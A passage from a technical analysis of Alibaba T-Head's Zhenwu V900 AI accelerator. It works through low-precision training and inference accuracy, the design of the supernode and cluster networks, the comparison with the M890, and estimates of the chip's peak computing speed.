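| Partial sums that chips exchange when they split a layer | BF16 |
| Main copy of the parameters, accumulated gradients, optimizer state | FP32 |

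The last row accounts for most of the memory, so 4-bit training speeds up the arithmetic but saves little space.

The comparison between NVFP4 and MXFP4 is more relevant to the V900, since T-Head names only MXFP4. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each format. The final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. Training in MXFP4 took 1.36 trillion tokens, 36% more, to match NVFP4's loss.

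That could use up the whole advantage over FP8. Suppose a chip has the GB200's speed ratios, and a training run needs 100 hours of matrix arithmetic in BF16:

- Entirely in FP8, the run takes 100 ÷ 2 = 50 hours.
- With 85% of the arithmetic in FP4 and 15% in BF16, it takes 85 ÷ 4 + 15 = 36 hours.
- With 36% more tokens, the second run takes 49 hours.

With the GB300's ratios, the last figure would be 40 hours, a modest saving. The 36% comes from one experiment with one recipe, and a better recipe or a finer scale could lower it. If T-Head's additional scale formats and block sizes bring the V900 close to NVFP4, they may matter more for training than the FP4 speed.

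NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 on a far larger scale, training Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model, on 20 trillion tokens. It again kept the last 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision. A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, and compared the losses with those of the NVFP4 run. The gap averaged less than 0.4%. It shrank to 0.03% for the last copy, but that figure is weak evidence about the effect of precision, because by then the loss was rising out of control in both formats.

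NVIDIA never found the cause of that second breakdown, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not fix it, so four-bit arithmetic was probably not what kept it going. NVIDIA resolved it by restarting from the 15-trillion-token point and lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, earlier than planned. It also shortened the planned training run to 20 trillion tokens.

Researchers have tried to train without the high-precision layers but have not yet succeeded at this scale. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several recipes and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, the final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and less than 0.81% above it for a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion. With every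 layer in NVFP4, training of the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens. In a smaller comparison in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, giving up the high-precision format in the last four layers raised the loss gap from 0.59% to 0.91%. This was a larger increase than from leaving out stochastic rounding, the Hadamard transform or the square blocks.

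Short trials are a poor test of a 4-bit training recipe. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first. T-Head or its customers would need long runs on the V900 itself before trusting it with 4-bit training.

### How much accuracy does a finished model lose?

Inference tolerates lower precision better than training does, because rounding errors do not feed back into the parameters. A developer can also choose which values to store in four bits. Storing only the parameters this way is enough to speed up decode. The faster FP4 arithmetic, which helps most in prefill, requires four-bit activations as well.

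Large models lose almost no accuracy when they use 8-bit numbers. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the 375-billion-parameter model running in FP8 scored within 0.7 points of its BF16 result on every test. The 32-billion model matched its BF16 result on average, while the 7-billion model lost 1.2 points. With 4-bit activations, the 375-billion model's average score on three tests fell by 0.74 points.

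*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of the Super model on 13 measures. NVFP4 scored lower on seven, higher on four and the same on two, and its average score was 0.15 points lower. Both versions scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The largest drop was from 24.4% to 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. NVFP4 scored higher by almost as much on GDPval, a set of workplace tasks, so differences of about two points may be due to chance.

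Small models lose more accuracy than large ones when converted to 4-bit numbers. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Converting it to NVFP4 lowered its score on AIME25, a mathematics competition, from 79.6% to 62.9%, and on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 62.2% to 55.4%. The model scored about 98% on the easy programming problems in both formats, but its score on the hard ones fell from 33.9% to 24.4%. Training the 4-bit model to imitate the original's outputs raised its AIME25 score to 68.5%, recovering about a third of the loss.

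The models Alibaba plans to run on the V900 are hundreds of times larger than this one, so they should lose much less accuracy. However, the Nemotron and Qwen3 tests used NVFP4, while the open version of Qwen3.8 that vLLM lists is in MXFP4. The coarser scales of MXFP4 would probably reduce accuracy somewhat unless the developers trained the model to tolerate them.

Developers rarely convert a whole model to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. In one 4-bit release described in *K2-Horizon*, the experts use four bits per parameter, the attention layers use eight, and the routers stay in BF16. Routers are the small parts that choose the experts for each token. This mix suits mixture-of-experts models because the experts hold most of the parameters, while an error in a router can send a token to the wrong expert.

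Long texts are a separate concern because an agent may build on its own small errors for many thousands of tokens. *K2-Horizon* notes that its short tests do not establish accuracy at the full length the models can handle. More reassuringly, Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 39.5% in both BF16 and NVFP4 on BrowseComp, a web research test in which it processed about 140,000 tokens per task.

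## How are V900 chips connected to one another?

The largest models need many chips, even in short number formats. Alibaba links these chips with two networks. The scale-up network connects chips within a supernode, a group of accelerators that software can treat as one machine, and lets each V900 exchange data at up to 1,200 GB/s. A much slower scale-out network joins many supernodes into a cluster. Alibaba Cloud holds that no single network could meet the needs of a cluster of 100,000 chips, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Why NPO Beats CPO for AI Data Center Scale‑up*.

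The servers also have a third connection, to the ordinary data-centre network. According to Alibaba Cloud's technical article on its Panjiu AL128 server, this connection carries users' requests, training data, stored KV caches and checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a fault.

### One memory for many chips

陈 (2026) reports in *一文看懂昇腾超节点* that a July 2026 white paper by 38 Chinese organisations defined a supernode as a system of tightly linked computing nodes with unified memory addressing. By this definition, a supernode needs both fast links and a single set of addresses for all its memory, even though that memory sits in separate machines. Together, 1,024 V900s have 221 TB of memory, so an address needs 48 bits (47 bits would only reach 141 TB). A program on one chip can use such an address to refer to any location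 in any other chip's memory.

T-Head also promises "native memory semantics", meaning that a chip reads and writes another chip's memory with the same kind of instruction it uses for its own, and the link hardware fetches the data. On a cluster network, a program has to queue a description of the transfer and notify a network card, which reads the description, collects the data and sends it. A general-purpose processor often handles the first steps, and for small messages this takes far longer than the transfer itself, as 李 (2026) explains in *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地*, an article on the Chinese cluster network scaleFabric. Newer cards take commands directly from the accelerator, but Alibaba Cloud objects that this kind of control work wastes the accelerator's computing cores.

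Even with shared memory addresses, a chip reaches its own memory faster than another chip's, so developers still have to decide carefully which chip holds which part of a model.

### What the chips send each other

The traffic depends on how developers split the model. Suppose Qwen3.8-Max, with its 92 layers and its 16 KB list of numbers for each token, runs on 16 chips:

| How developers split the model | What the chips send | Total per token |
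|---|---|---|
| By layer: each chip holds five or six whole layers | The list, from one chip to the next, 15 times | 0.25 MB |
| By matrix: each chip holds a piece of every table | Partial sums, in each of the 92 layers | 45 MB |
| By expert: each chip holds some of the experts | The list to 10 experts and their results back, in each layer | up to 30 MB |

The matrix row assumes one sum per layer and the ring method from the section on memory. The expert row assumes that every layer has experts and that all ten are on other chips.

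Splitting by layer produces so little traffic that a slow network can carry it. However, each token passes through the chips one after another, so adding chips doesn't speed up the processing of a single text, and chips sit idle unless the software keeps several batches of text moving through them. Splitting by matrix does speed up a single text because all 16 chips work on the same token at once, but the chips must wait for each other in every layer.

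Splitting a model's experts across chips makes the traffic between them irregular. The router picks experts separately for each token, so any chip may have to send data to any other, and a popular expert can receive many tokens at once. Each chip therefore needs full bandwidth to every other chip in the group, which a switch provides. Fast links to only a few neighbours are of limited use.

In 2025 Alibaba Cloud wrote that 8 to 32 chips can handle a single inference task, but that 32 to 128 would serve users better because of the growing number of experts and the KV caches of long sessions.

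### The M890 supernode

T-Head introduced the ICN Switch 1.0, a chip that takes in data at one port and sends it out at another, together with the M890. According to Alibaba (2026), the switch has a total bandwidth of 25.6 terabits per second and connects 64 accelerators without congestion. Mujtaba reports in *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* that it passes data between chips in less than 150 nanoseconds. 钟 notes that the previous generation, the 810E, worked in groups of only 16.

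One switch cannot carry everything that 64 M890s can send:

25.6 Tb/s ÷ 64 chips = 400 Gb/s per chip = 50 GB/s per chip.

An M890 has an inter-chip bandwidth of 800 GB/s, so a group needs 800 ÷ 50 = 16 switches, each linked to all 64 chips. This assumes that T-Head counts traffic the same way for the chip and the switch. Manufacturers usually state a switch's bandwidth for one direction, but for accelerators they often add the two directions together. If the 800 GB/s is such a sum, an M890 has 400 GB/s in each direction, and eight switches are enough.

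The layout of the AL128 suggests that it probably has 16 switch chips. An Alibaba Cloud article describes 16 boards with four accelerators each at the front of the rack and eight switch boards at the back. The switch boards stand at right angles to the accelerator boards, so each accelerator board plugs directly into every switch board without cables. In the article's example, every accelerator has 16 ports, two for each switch board. Each switch board therefore has 128 links, which require two 64-port switch chips, or 16 chips across the eight boards. However, the article is older than the M890, covers accelerators from several manufacturers and also allows for boards with a single switch chip, so the number is not certain.

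According to the same article, the AL128 server holds two groups of 64 chips, one above the other. Alibaba Cloud writes that joining them with a single switch between any two chips would require switch chips with 128 ports, and the current switch connects only 64 chips. An AL128 full of M890s is therefore most likely two supernodes in one rack, which would also explain why Alibaba Cloud rents out M890s in groups of 64. However, China Daily reports that Alibaba's server can link 128 chips with a latency (the delay before data arrives) in the hundreds of nanoseconds. A latency above 150 nanoseconds would fit a route between the two groups that passes through more than one switch, but Alibaba has not described such a route.

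Alibaba's figure of "petabyte-per second" bandwidth inside the AL128 looks wrong. The links of 128 M890s add up to 128 × 800 GB/s = 102 TB/s. That is about a tenth of a petabyte per second, or 0.8 petabits per second, so someone probably confused bits with bytes.

### The V900 supernode

T-Head promises full bandwidth among more than a thousand chips in the V900 supernode. On the day the V900 launched, Alibaba Cloud also presented a server called the Panjiu AL64. It holds 64 accelerators, and up to 1,024 can share one scale-up network without losing bandwidth, according to 中华网's *全球首发SNPO光互连超节点服务器亮相云栖大会* (2026). That article lists the Zhenwu series only as one of several that work with the server's optical links. But *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026), on the technology site DoNews, describes a V900 supernode with the same kind of links and the same size, so the AL64 is almost certainly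 the V900's server. A full supernode would then consist of 16 AL64s.

The AL64's switching equipment has 51.2 Tb/s of bandwidth and 64 optical ports of 800 Gb/s. These figures must describe one of several switches. If they covered the whole server, each chip would have only 100 GB/s of bandwidth outside the server, and 1,024 chips could not communicate at full bandwidth. At 100 GB/s per port, a V900 needs 12 ports to reach 1,200 GB/s, or six if that figure counts both directions.

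A switch with 64 ports cannot reach 1,024 chips directly. Network engineers usually solve this with two layers of switches. For each of a V900's 12 ports, the supernode would need

- 32 lower switches, each with 32 links down to chips and 32 links up
- 16 upper switches, each with a link to or from all 32 lower ones, doubled to fill its 64 ports.

That makes 48 switches per port and 576 in all. Sixteen separate groups of 64 chips would need only 192, so the larger supernode uses three times as many switches for the same number of chips. Data may also have to pass through three switches instead of one, which would take up to 450 nanoseconds at the M890's 150 nanoseconds per switch. All of this is inferred from the port count, since Alibaba has not published the layout. Dividing each switch into 512 ports of 100 Gb/s would still require a second layer, because one switch would reach only half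 of the chips.

In its AL128 article, Alibaba Cloud had argued against using two layers of switches, which it considered "of little significance" because of the added delay. It called 128 chips the most cost-effective size and expected to need groups of 256 to 512 only for models with more than 100 trillion parameters. It was thinking mainly of inference. Training probably explains the change, because training a 10-trillion-parameter model with Adam requires 741 V900s, which is far more than 128 but fits in a supernode of 1,024.

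#### Why the links use light

At these speeds, electrical signals fade too quickly in copper to connect all 16 servers, so Alibaba Cloud converts the signals to light. Its design, which it calls scale-up near-packaged optics (SNPO), places the converters on the circuit board close to the chip. Most data centres put them in plugs at the front panel, which are bulky and require the signal to cross the whole board. Some manufacturers build the converters into the chip's package, which gives the shortest path, but Alibaba Cloud says this makes the accelerator fail more often and requires close cooperation between chip and optics manufacturers.

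An SNPO module carries 3.2 Tb/s and measures about 18 by 43 millimetres. A copper module fits the same socket, so a server can use copper for short links and optical modules for long ones. 中华网 lists two optical versions: one with an external laser, which draws up to 26 watts, and one with built-in lasers, which draws up to 10. Carrying all of a V900's 1,200 GB/s (9.6 Tb/s) optically would take three modules and 30 to 78 watts. For 1,024 chips, the total would be 31 to 80 kilowatts, not counting the modules at the switches.

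Optical links also introduce new faults. Alibaba Cloud notes that optical parts are sensitive to heat and dust, and that technicians may have to replace a whole bundle if one fibre breaks. In a supernode with thousands of modules, they would make such repairs routinely.

中华网 calls the AL64 the world's first supernode server with SNPO. The "S" is important to this claim because Huawei had announced a supernode with near-packaged optics (NPO) five days earlier (杨, 2026, *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*).

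The AL64's compute modules can draw up to 3,500 watts. This is the closest figure to a power specification for the V900, but it is a server limit, and 中华网 does not give the number of chips per module.

#### The chips around the accelerator

According to Wu, the V900's server uses the Panmai network card to connect to the network between supernodes and the Zhenyue controller to manage its solid-state drives. Storage has to be fast because checkpoints are large. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the FP32 parameters and Adam's optimizer state take up 120 TB. In the AL128, each general-purpose processor node serves 8, 16 or 32 accelerators and has a network card of 400 to 800 Gb/s. With 16 accelerators per node and 400 Gb/s cards, a group of 1,024 accelerators could write 3.2 TB/s and save the model in 38 seconds, if the drives can write that fast. The V900's server may have different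 ratios.

T-Head plans to release the Yitian 750 in 2029. This general-purpose server processor can connect directly to Zhenwu accelerators over the ICN links.

### The network between supernodes

For the network that will join V900 supernodes, 李 gives a total bandwidth of 200 petabits per second (Pb/s), a latency of 6 microseconds and a maximum of 500,000 chips. Dividing the bandwidth by the number of chips gives

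200 Pb/s ÷ 500,000 = 400 Gb/s per chip = 50 GB/s per chip.

Alibaba has not published this figure, and the calculation assumes that the 200 Pb/s is the combined bandwidth of all the chips' connections. The figure is probably right, because 400 Gb/s is a standard speed for network cards and the lower end of what Alibaba Cloud planned for each accelerator in the AL128.

A V900 would thus have 24 times as much bandwidth inside its supernode as it has to the rest of the cluster. The ratio falls to 12 if the 1,200 GB/s is the total for both directions, because network cards can normally run at full speed in each direction.

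The press release's "supernode cluster" of 500,000 cards consists of many supernodes, about 490 if each has 1,024 chips. Unified memory addressing covers the thousand or so chips inside each supernode. To reach chips in other supernodes, a V900 has to send data through the network card.

The limit of 500,000 probably comes from the switches. A designer can split each chip's 400 Gb/s connection into four of 100 Gb/s and build four separate networks, called planes, each of which reaches every chip. With two layers of switches that have *k* ports each, a plane can connect

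*k* × *k* ÷ 2 chips.

A two-layer network of 51.2 Tb/s switches, each with 512 ports of 100 Gb/s, can connect 131,072 chips. This is close to the maximum of 130,000 that 钟 reports for HPN 8.0, the network Alibaba Cloud uses for the M890. Switches with twice the bandwidth would have 1,024 ports each and could connect 524,288 chips, close to the V900's 500,000. Alibaba has not confirmed this layout, but Huawei describes a network of two layers and four planes for its own supernodes, with a maximum of 512,000 cards.

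### How long does a transfer take?

The table compares one V900 sending data to another at each level. It treats both bandwidths as available in one direction.

| Data | Inside a supernode (1,200 GB/s) | Between supernodes (50 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 0.83 ms | 20 ms |
| KV cache of Qwen3.8 for a million tokens, 47 GB | 39 ms | 0.94 s |
| One token's list between layers, 16 KB | 0.2 to 0.5 µs | 6.3 µs |

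Operators often run prefill and decode on different chips, so the KV cache has to move between them. Sending it from a single chip would delay the start of the answer by almost a second, which a user would notice. But the cache is usually spread over several chips that send their parts at the same time, and sixteen chips would need about 0.06 seconds.

Latency accounts for nearly all the time needed to send the short list in the last row. The values inside the supernode assume 150 nanoseconds per switch, as with the M890, and one to three switches. Between supernodes, sending 16 KB takes 0.3 microseconds, and latency adds another 6 microseconds. Latency on these links is more than half of the total time for any message shorter than 300 KB.

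Developers avoid splitting a matrix across supernodes because the delay at each communication step adds up. With 16 chips in a ring, each sum takes 30 steps, so Qwen3.8's 92 layers require 2,760 steps per token. At 6 microseconds each, the steps take 16.6 milliseconds, which would limit a single text to 60 tokens a second even if the arithmetic took no time. At 150 nanoseconds each, they take 0.4 milliseconds.

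Training also produces traffic that suits the slower network much better. Developers run many copies of the model on different texts, and the copies average their gradients after each step. For 10 trillion parameters, the gradients take up 20 TB at two bytes each. If every supernode holds one copy on about a thousand chips, each chip has 20 GB of gradients. Averaging them in a ring requires each chip to send almost twice that amount, about 40 GB, which takes 0.8 seconds at 50 GB/s. The chips do this once per training step, after processing millions of tokens, whereas they exchange partial sums in every layer. The software can also send the gradients of some layers while the chips are still calculating the others, so the transfer delays training by less than 0.8 seconds.

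Six microseconds is slow for the switches alone. According to 李's article on scaleFabric, data crosses three of that network's switches in less than one microsecond. Alibaba has not said where its measurement starts and ends, but the figure may include delays from the network cards and software at both ends, as well as the time light takes to travel through the fibre. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, and a cluster of 500,000 chips would probably fill several buildings.

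### What exists so far

TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud has been renting out groups of 64 M890s since August, at first from its data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The V900's supernodes are due in 2027. 中华网 reports that Alibaba Cloud has begun deployment trials of the optical links in the AL64 but is not yet using them commercially. Since the V900 is not yet in mass production, these trials must use early samples or other accelerators.

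The maximum cluster sizes are limits of the network design, and Alibaba has revised them repeatedly. Alibaba Cloud gave a limit of 100,000 cards when it presented HPN 8.0 in September 2025. By August 2026 the limit was 130,000, with the possibility of extending the network to a million. A month later Alibaba announced a limit of 500,000 for the V900's newer network. T-Head had shipped about 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all types by May 2026, only slightly more than one full V900 cluster would need.

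## How does the V900 differ from the M890?

On paper, the V900 is a scaled-up M890. It supports the same range of number formats and has 50% more memory and inter-chip bandwidth. T-Head promises three times the performance. The M890 had similar increases over the 810E, the first Zhenwu chip.

| | Zhenwu 810E | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented | 29 January 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
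| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory type | HBM2e | HBM3, according to press reports | Not published |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Number formats | FP32, TF32, BF16, FP16, INT8 | FP32 down to FP4 | FP32 down to FP4 |
| Performance, according to Alibaba | – | 3 × the 810E | 3 × the M890 |

The V900 adds more ways of scaling blocks of low-precision numbers, and more than a thousand V900s can work as one system, whereas the M890's switch chip connects groups of 64. The big change in number formats came with the M890, which calculates in FP8 and FP4 directly. For the 810E, Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* list matrix instructions for 16-bit numbers, TF32 (a shortened FP32) and INT8 (8-bit whole numbers), but none for FP8 or FP4. The 810E's software could store parameters in four bits to save memory, but the arithmetic still ran in 16 bits.

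The three chips are further apart than their presentation dates suggest. Chinese state television showed the 810E in September 2025, four months before its launch, and the roadmap that Mujtaba reproduces dates it to the second quarter of 2024. By that roadmap date, the M890 came about two years after the 810E, while the V900 will follow the M890 in less than a year if T-Head keeps to its plan. T-Head is therefore promising the same threefold gain in less than half the time.

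### Less memory and bandwidth for each operation

Suppose that "performance" means computing speed. From the M890 to the V900, speed triples while memory capacity and inter-chip bandwidth each grow by half. For each unit of computing speed, that leaves

1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5,

or half the memory and half the link bandwidth that the M890 had. The step from the 810E to the M890 also halved the memory per unit of computing speed, and it cut the link bandwidth to 38%, because the links became only 14% faster. Over both steps, computing speed grows ninefold, and each unit of it keeps a quarter of the memory and about a fifth of the link bandwidth.

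Nvidia's chips have developed in a similar way. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, computing speed grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold from the A100 to the B200, two generations later. Designers can add arithmetic units to a chip more easily than external connections.

The imbalance matters most when chips have to wait for each other. Suppose that a group of M890s takes 100 milliseconds for one training step, of which 80 go to arithmetic and 20 to waiting for data from other chips. The same number of V900s would need

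80 ÷ 3 + 20 ÷ 1.5 = 40 milliseconds.

The step is 2.5 times as fast, not three times, and waiting now takes up a third of it instead of a fifth.

It is also harder to hide a transfer behind other arithmetic on the V900, because arithmetic finishes three times as fast as on the M890 and transfers only 1.5 times as fast. If a transfer took more than half as long as the arithmetic on the M890, the V900 will have to wait for it.

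The larger memory makes up for some of this. Two thirds as many V900s can hold the same model, so each chip does 1.5 times as much of the arithmetic. When developers split the model by matrix, each chip still sends about the same amount of data. The training step then takes

80 × 1.5 ÷ 3 + 20 ÷ 1.5 = 53 milliseconds

on two thirds of the chips, which is 2.8 times as much work per chip as on the M890. Customers who replace M890s with fewer V900s should therefore get closer to the full factor of three than customers who replace them one for one.

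### Which work gains the full factor of three?

If computing speed triples, the gain for each kind of work depends on what limits it:

| Work | Main limit | Gain per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic in training; prefill of long prompts | Computing speed | 3 |
| Sending large amounts of data within a supernode | Inter-chip bandwidth | 1.5 |
| Holding parameters | Memory capacity | 1.5 |
| Decode | Memory bandwidth | Unknown |
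| Sending short messages between chips | Latency | None, unless the switches become faster |

T-Head has not published either chip's memory bandwidth, so the gain in decode speed is unknown. To generate a single text three times as fast, the V900 would have to read its memory three times as fast as the M890. Nvidia took two generations to quadruple memory bandwidth, about a doubling each time, so tripling it in one generation would be unusual.

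Operators can still use the extra computing speed by serving more people at once. How many texts they must generate together to use it fully depends on the ratio of peak computing speed to memory bandwidth. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix arithmetic for Huawei's chips, puts this ratio at about 153 operations per byte for Nvidia's A100 and 295 for its H100. In a 16-bit format, an H100 must therefore generate about 295 texts at once to reach its peak speed, ignoring the KV cache.

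If the V900 calculates three times as fast as the M890 but reads its memory only twice as fast, it needs to process 1.5 times as many texts at once. It should have room for them, because sixteen V900s running Qwen3.8-Max in MXFP4 have 2.6 times as much memory left for users' texts as sixteen M890s.

### What could "three times" mean?

Alibaba does not specify the workload or number format behind its claim of a threefold gain. The press release refers only to "performance", TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026) to "computing performance", and 赵 to "single-chip performance". If 赵's wording is exact, the threefold gain excludes any benefit from the larger supernode. Some of the gain could still come from more silicon, because "chip" may here mean a package with several dies.

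The most straightforward reading is that the threefold figure refers to peak speed in the same format. The V900 would then perform three times as many operations per second as the M890 in each of FP16, FP8 and FP4, and the calculations above would apply.

A manufacturer can also compare peak speeds in different formats, and a shorter format alone can double the speed, as *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) notes for FP8. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Alibaba compared the V900 in FP4 with the M890 in FP8. If it had, and FP4 ran twice as fast as FP8, the V900 would be only 1.5 times as fast as the M890 in the same format. The M890 already supported FP4, so adding that format cannot explain the V900's gain. A change of format is a more plausible explanation for the gain from the 810E to the M890, because the 810E supported neither FP8 nor FP4.

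However, a chip can support FP4 without running it any faster than FP8. If this is true of the M890, T-Head could have made FP4 twice as fast as FP8 when it reworked the matrix unit. Making every other format 1.5 times as fast would then be enough to triple the speed in FP4. Someone training a model in BF16 would get a speedup of 1.5 times instead of the advertised three.

Sparsity can account for another factor of two in quoted speeds. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if developers set half of the parameters in each small group to zero, and manufacturers often quote the speed with this feature in use. For AMD's MI300X accelerator, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) lists 1,307 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) in 16-bit formats without sparsity and 2,615 with it. Alibaba Cloud's notes list sparse matrix instructions for the 810E, so T-Head can also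 quote either speed. Most language models are not sparse in this way and run at the lower speed.

Alibaba's "three times" could also be a measured result. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes software for training on Nvidia chips, reports that the GB200 and GB300 process about three times as many tokens per second as the H100 when training two mixture-of-experts models. This claim is much more informative than Alibaba's because it specifies the task and the hardware. The paper also reports that each H100 reached 368 teraFLOPS in FP8 when training one of the models, DeepSeek-V3. That is about 19% of the chip's peak, if FP8 runs twice as fast as the 989 teraFLOPS that *SGEMM-cube* gives for 16-bit formats.

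Measured speed and peak speed can grow at different rates. The B200, which uses the same generation of Nvidia technology as the GB200, has a 16-bit peak only about 2.2 times that of the H100, judging by the sevenfold growth since the A100. Training sped up by more than that because memory bandwidth and native MXFP8 support also helped. A measured threefold gain in training speed would be better for the V900's buyers than a tripled peak, because it would show that the memory and links had kept up.

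In inference, throughput could even triple without any increase in FLOPS. Take the sixteen-chip groups that run Qwen3.8-Max, and suppose that the V900 reads its memory 1.7 times as fast as the M890:

- With the memory full, each step of decode reads 1.5 times as much data, so it takes 1.5 ÷ 1.7 = 0.88 times as long.
- Each step adds a token to 2.6 times as many texts.
- The group writes 2.6 ÷ 0.88, or about three, times as many tokens per second.

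This works as long as the M890's arithmetic units were idle at least two thirds of the time, which is common in decode. Any single text would appear only about 13% faster.

Software also affects any measured comparison. Alibaba reports that its model Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours rewriting an M890 kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and that the new version ran ten times as fast as the chip manufacturer's own. One kernel is a small part of a complete system, but the example shows how much a measurement can depend on the code T-Head chooses for each chip.

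The claim that the V900 has three times the M890's performance most likely refers to peak computing speed. The figure already appeared in the May roadmap, when the V900's planned release was more than a year away, so T-Head could not have measured it on finished chips. Designers can calculate peak speed early from the number of arithmetic units and the planned clock speed. T-Head could also have simulated a workload, but then it could have named that workload, and it did not.

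### A rough estimate of peak speed

If "three times" does mean peak speed, one can estimate the V900's FLOPS from the 810E's. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* relays a report that the 810E was comparable to Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China under United States export controls. The H20 reaches about 148 teraFLOPS in 16-bit formats. Two threefold steps give

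148 × 3 × 3 = 1,332 teraFLOPS.

This is close to the MI300X's peak without sparsity and about a third above the H100's. But each link in the chain is weak.

#### Was the 810E as fast as the H20?

The comparison with Nvidia's H20 goes back to a chart shown on Chinese state television in September 2025, which listed the 810E under the name PPU. The technology site Tom's Hardware says the chart implied "performance parity", but TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025) gives the chart's title as a comparison of "key parameters". 王 (2025), on the electronics site 与非网, discusses memory capacity, memory type and inter-chip bandwidth, none of which measures computing speed. Both chips have 96 GB of memory, but the H20 has newer memory and faster links, at 900 GB/s. Caixin's *Alibaba’s New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI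 Chip Success* (2026) also ranks the 810E by its memory, links and server interface.

Another claim from the 810E's launch contradicts the idea that it matches the H20 in computing speed. TrendForce relayed that the chip's overall performance surpassed that of Nvidia's A800, an A100 with slower links. The A800 has the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOPS, more than twice the H20's, so a chip cannot match the H20 and beat the A800 on that measure. TechNode adds that "some upgraded versions" of the 810E surpass the A100, so there may be several versions with different speeds.

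Better evidence comes from a customer. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling Team at Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, lists five accelerators on which it trained its models, without naming them:

| Device | Peak speed (teraFLOPS) | Memory | FP8 | Probable identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | No | Huawei Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | No | Zhenwu 810E |
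| C | 312 | 80 GB | No | Nvidia A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | Yes | Nvidia H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | Yes | Nvidia H20 |

The speeds of devices C and D match the 16-bit peaks of the A100 and H100 without sparsity, so the column probably gives that measure throughout. Device E's speed matches the H20's figure to within one teraFLOPS. Device B has the same memory capacity as the 810E, and neither supports FP8. A commenter on the forum Hacker News also identified the 96 GB device with HBM2e memory as T-Head's PPU. If device B is the 810E, the 810E has about four fifths of the H20's peak speed, and the estimate for the V900 falls to 120 × 9 = 1,080 teraFLOPS.

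#### How exact are the two factors of three?

Alibaba may have rounded both figures. If each "three" stands for a number between 2.5 and 3.5, their product is between 6.3 and 12.3. Multiplying the H20's speed by that range gives 925 to 1,813 teraFLOPS.

The error would be larger if the speedup applied only to the shortest formats. If the V900 is three times as fast as the M890 in FP4 but 1.5 times as fast in 16-bit formats, its 16-bit peak is only 148 × 3 × 1.5 = 666 teraFLOPS. The speedup from the 810E to the M890 could also be limited to the shortest formats.

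#### Do the M890's reported figures agree?

Mujtaba reports that the M890 is three times as fast as the H20, which would be 444 teraFLOPS. This agrees with the estimate but may not be independent evidence, because the same ratio follows from the claims that the 810E equals the H20 and that the M890 is three times as fast as the 810E.

The same article gives the M890 a peak of 0.6 petaFLOPS (600 teraFLOPS) in FP16, which is four times the H20's speed. Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* gives the same figure. Mujtaba also calls the M890 comparable to the A100, which peaks at about half that speed without sparsity and at 624 teraFLOPS with it. The M890's 0.6 petaFLOPS could therefore also be a figure with sparsity, in which case its peak without sparsity would be 300 teraFLOPS, twice the H20's.

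The different starting points lead to these 16-bit peaks, in teraFLOPS:

| Starting point | 810E | M890 | V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 810E equals the H20 | 148 | 444 | 1,332 |
| The 810E is Ant Group's device B | 120 | 360 | 1,080 |
| The M890 reaches 600 without sparsity | 200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| The M890 reaches 600 with sparsity | 100 | 300 | 900 |

If Alibaba's factors hold in 16-bit formats, a reasonable central estimate for the V900's 16-bit peak is about 1,300 teraFLOPS, with a plausible range of 900 to 1,800. If the chip runs FP8 twice as fast as 16-bit formats, its FP8 peak would be about 2.7 petaFLOPS, with a range of 1.8 to 3.6. An FP4 estimate would be much less certain, because the ratio of FP4 to FP8 performance differs even between two versions of the same Nvidia generation.

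The range is wide enough to affect a customer's plans. Training the earlier example model, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data, on 10,000 V900s in 16-bit formats at 30% utilisation would take 17 days at the central estimate, 26 days at the bottom of the range and 13 at the top.

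## What work is the V900 meant for, and what software does it need?

T-Head intends the V900 for training models with a trillion parameters or more, running trained models in low-precision number formats, and serving AI agents. This work depends on software because developers describe models in a general programming language that the chip can't execute directly.

### Training the next Qwen models

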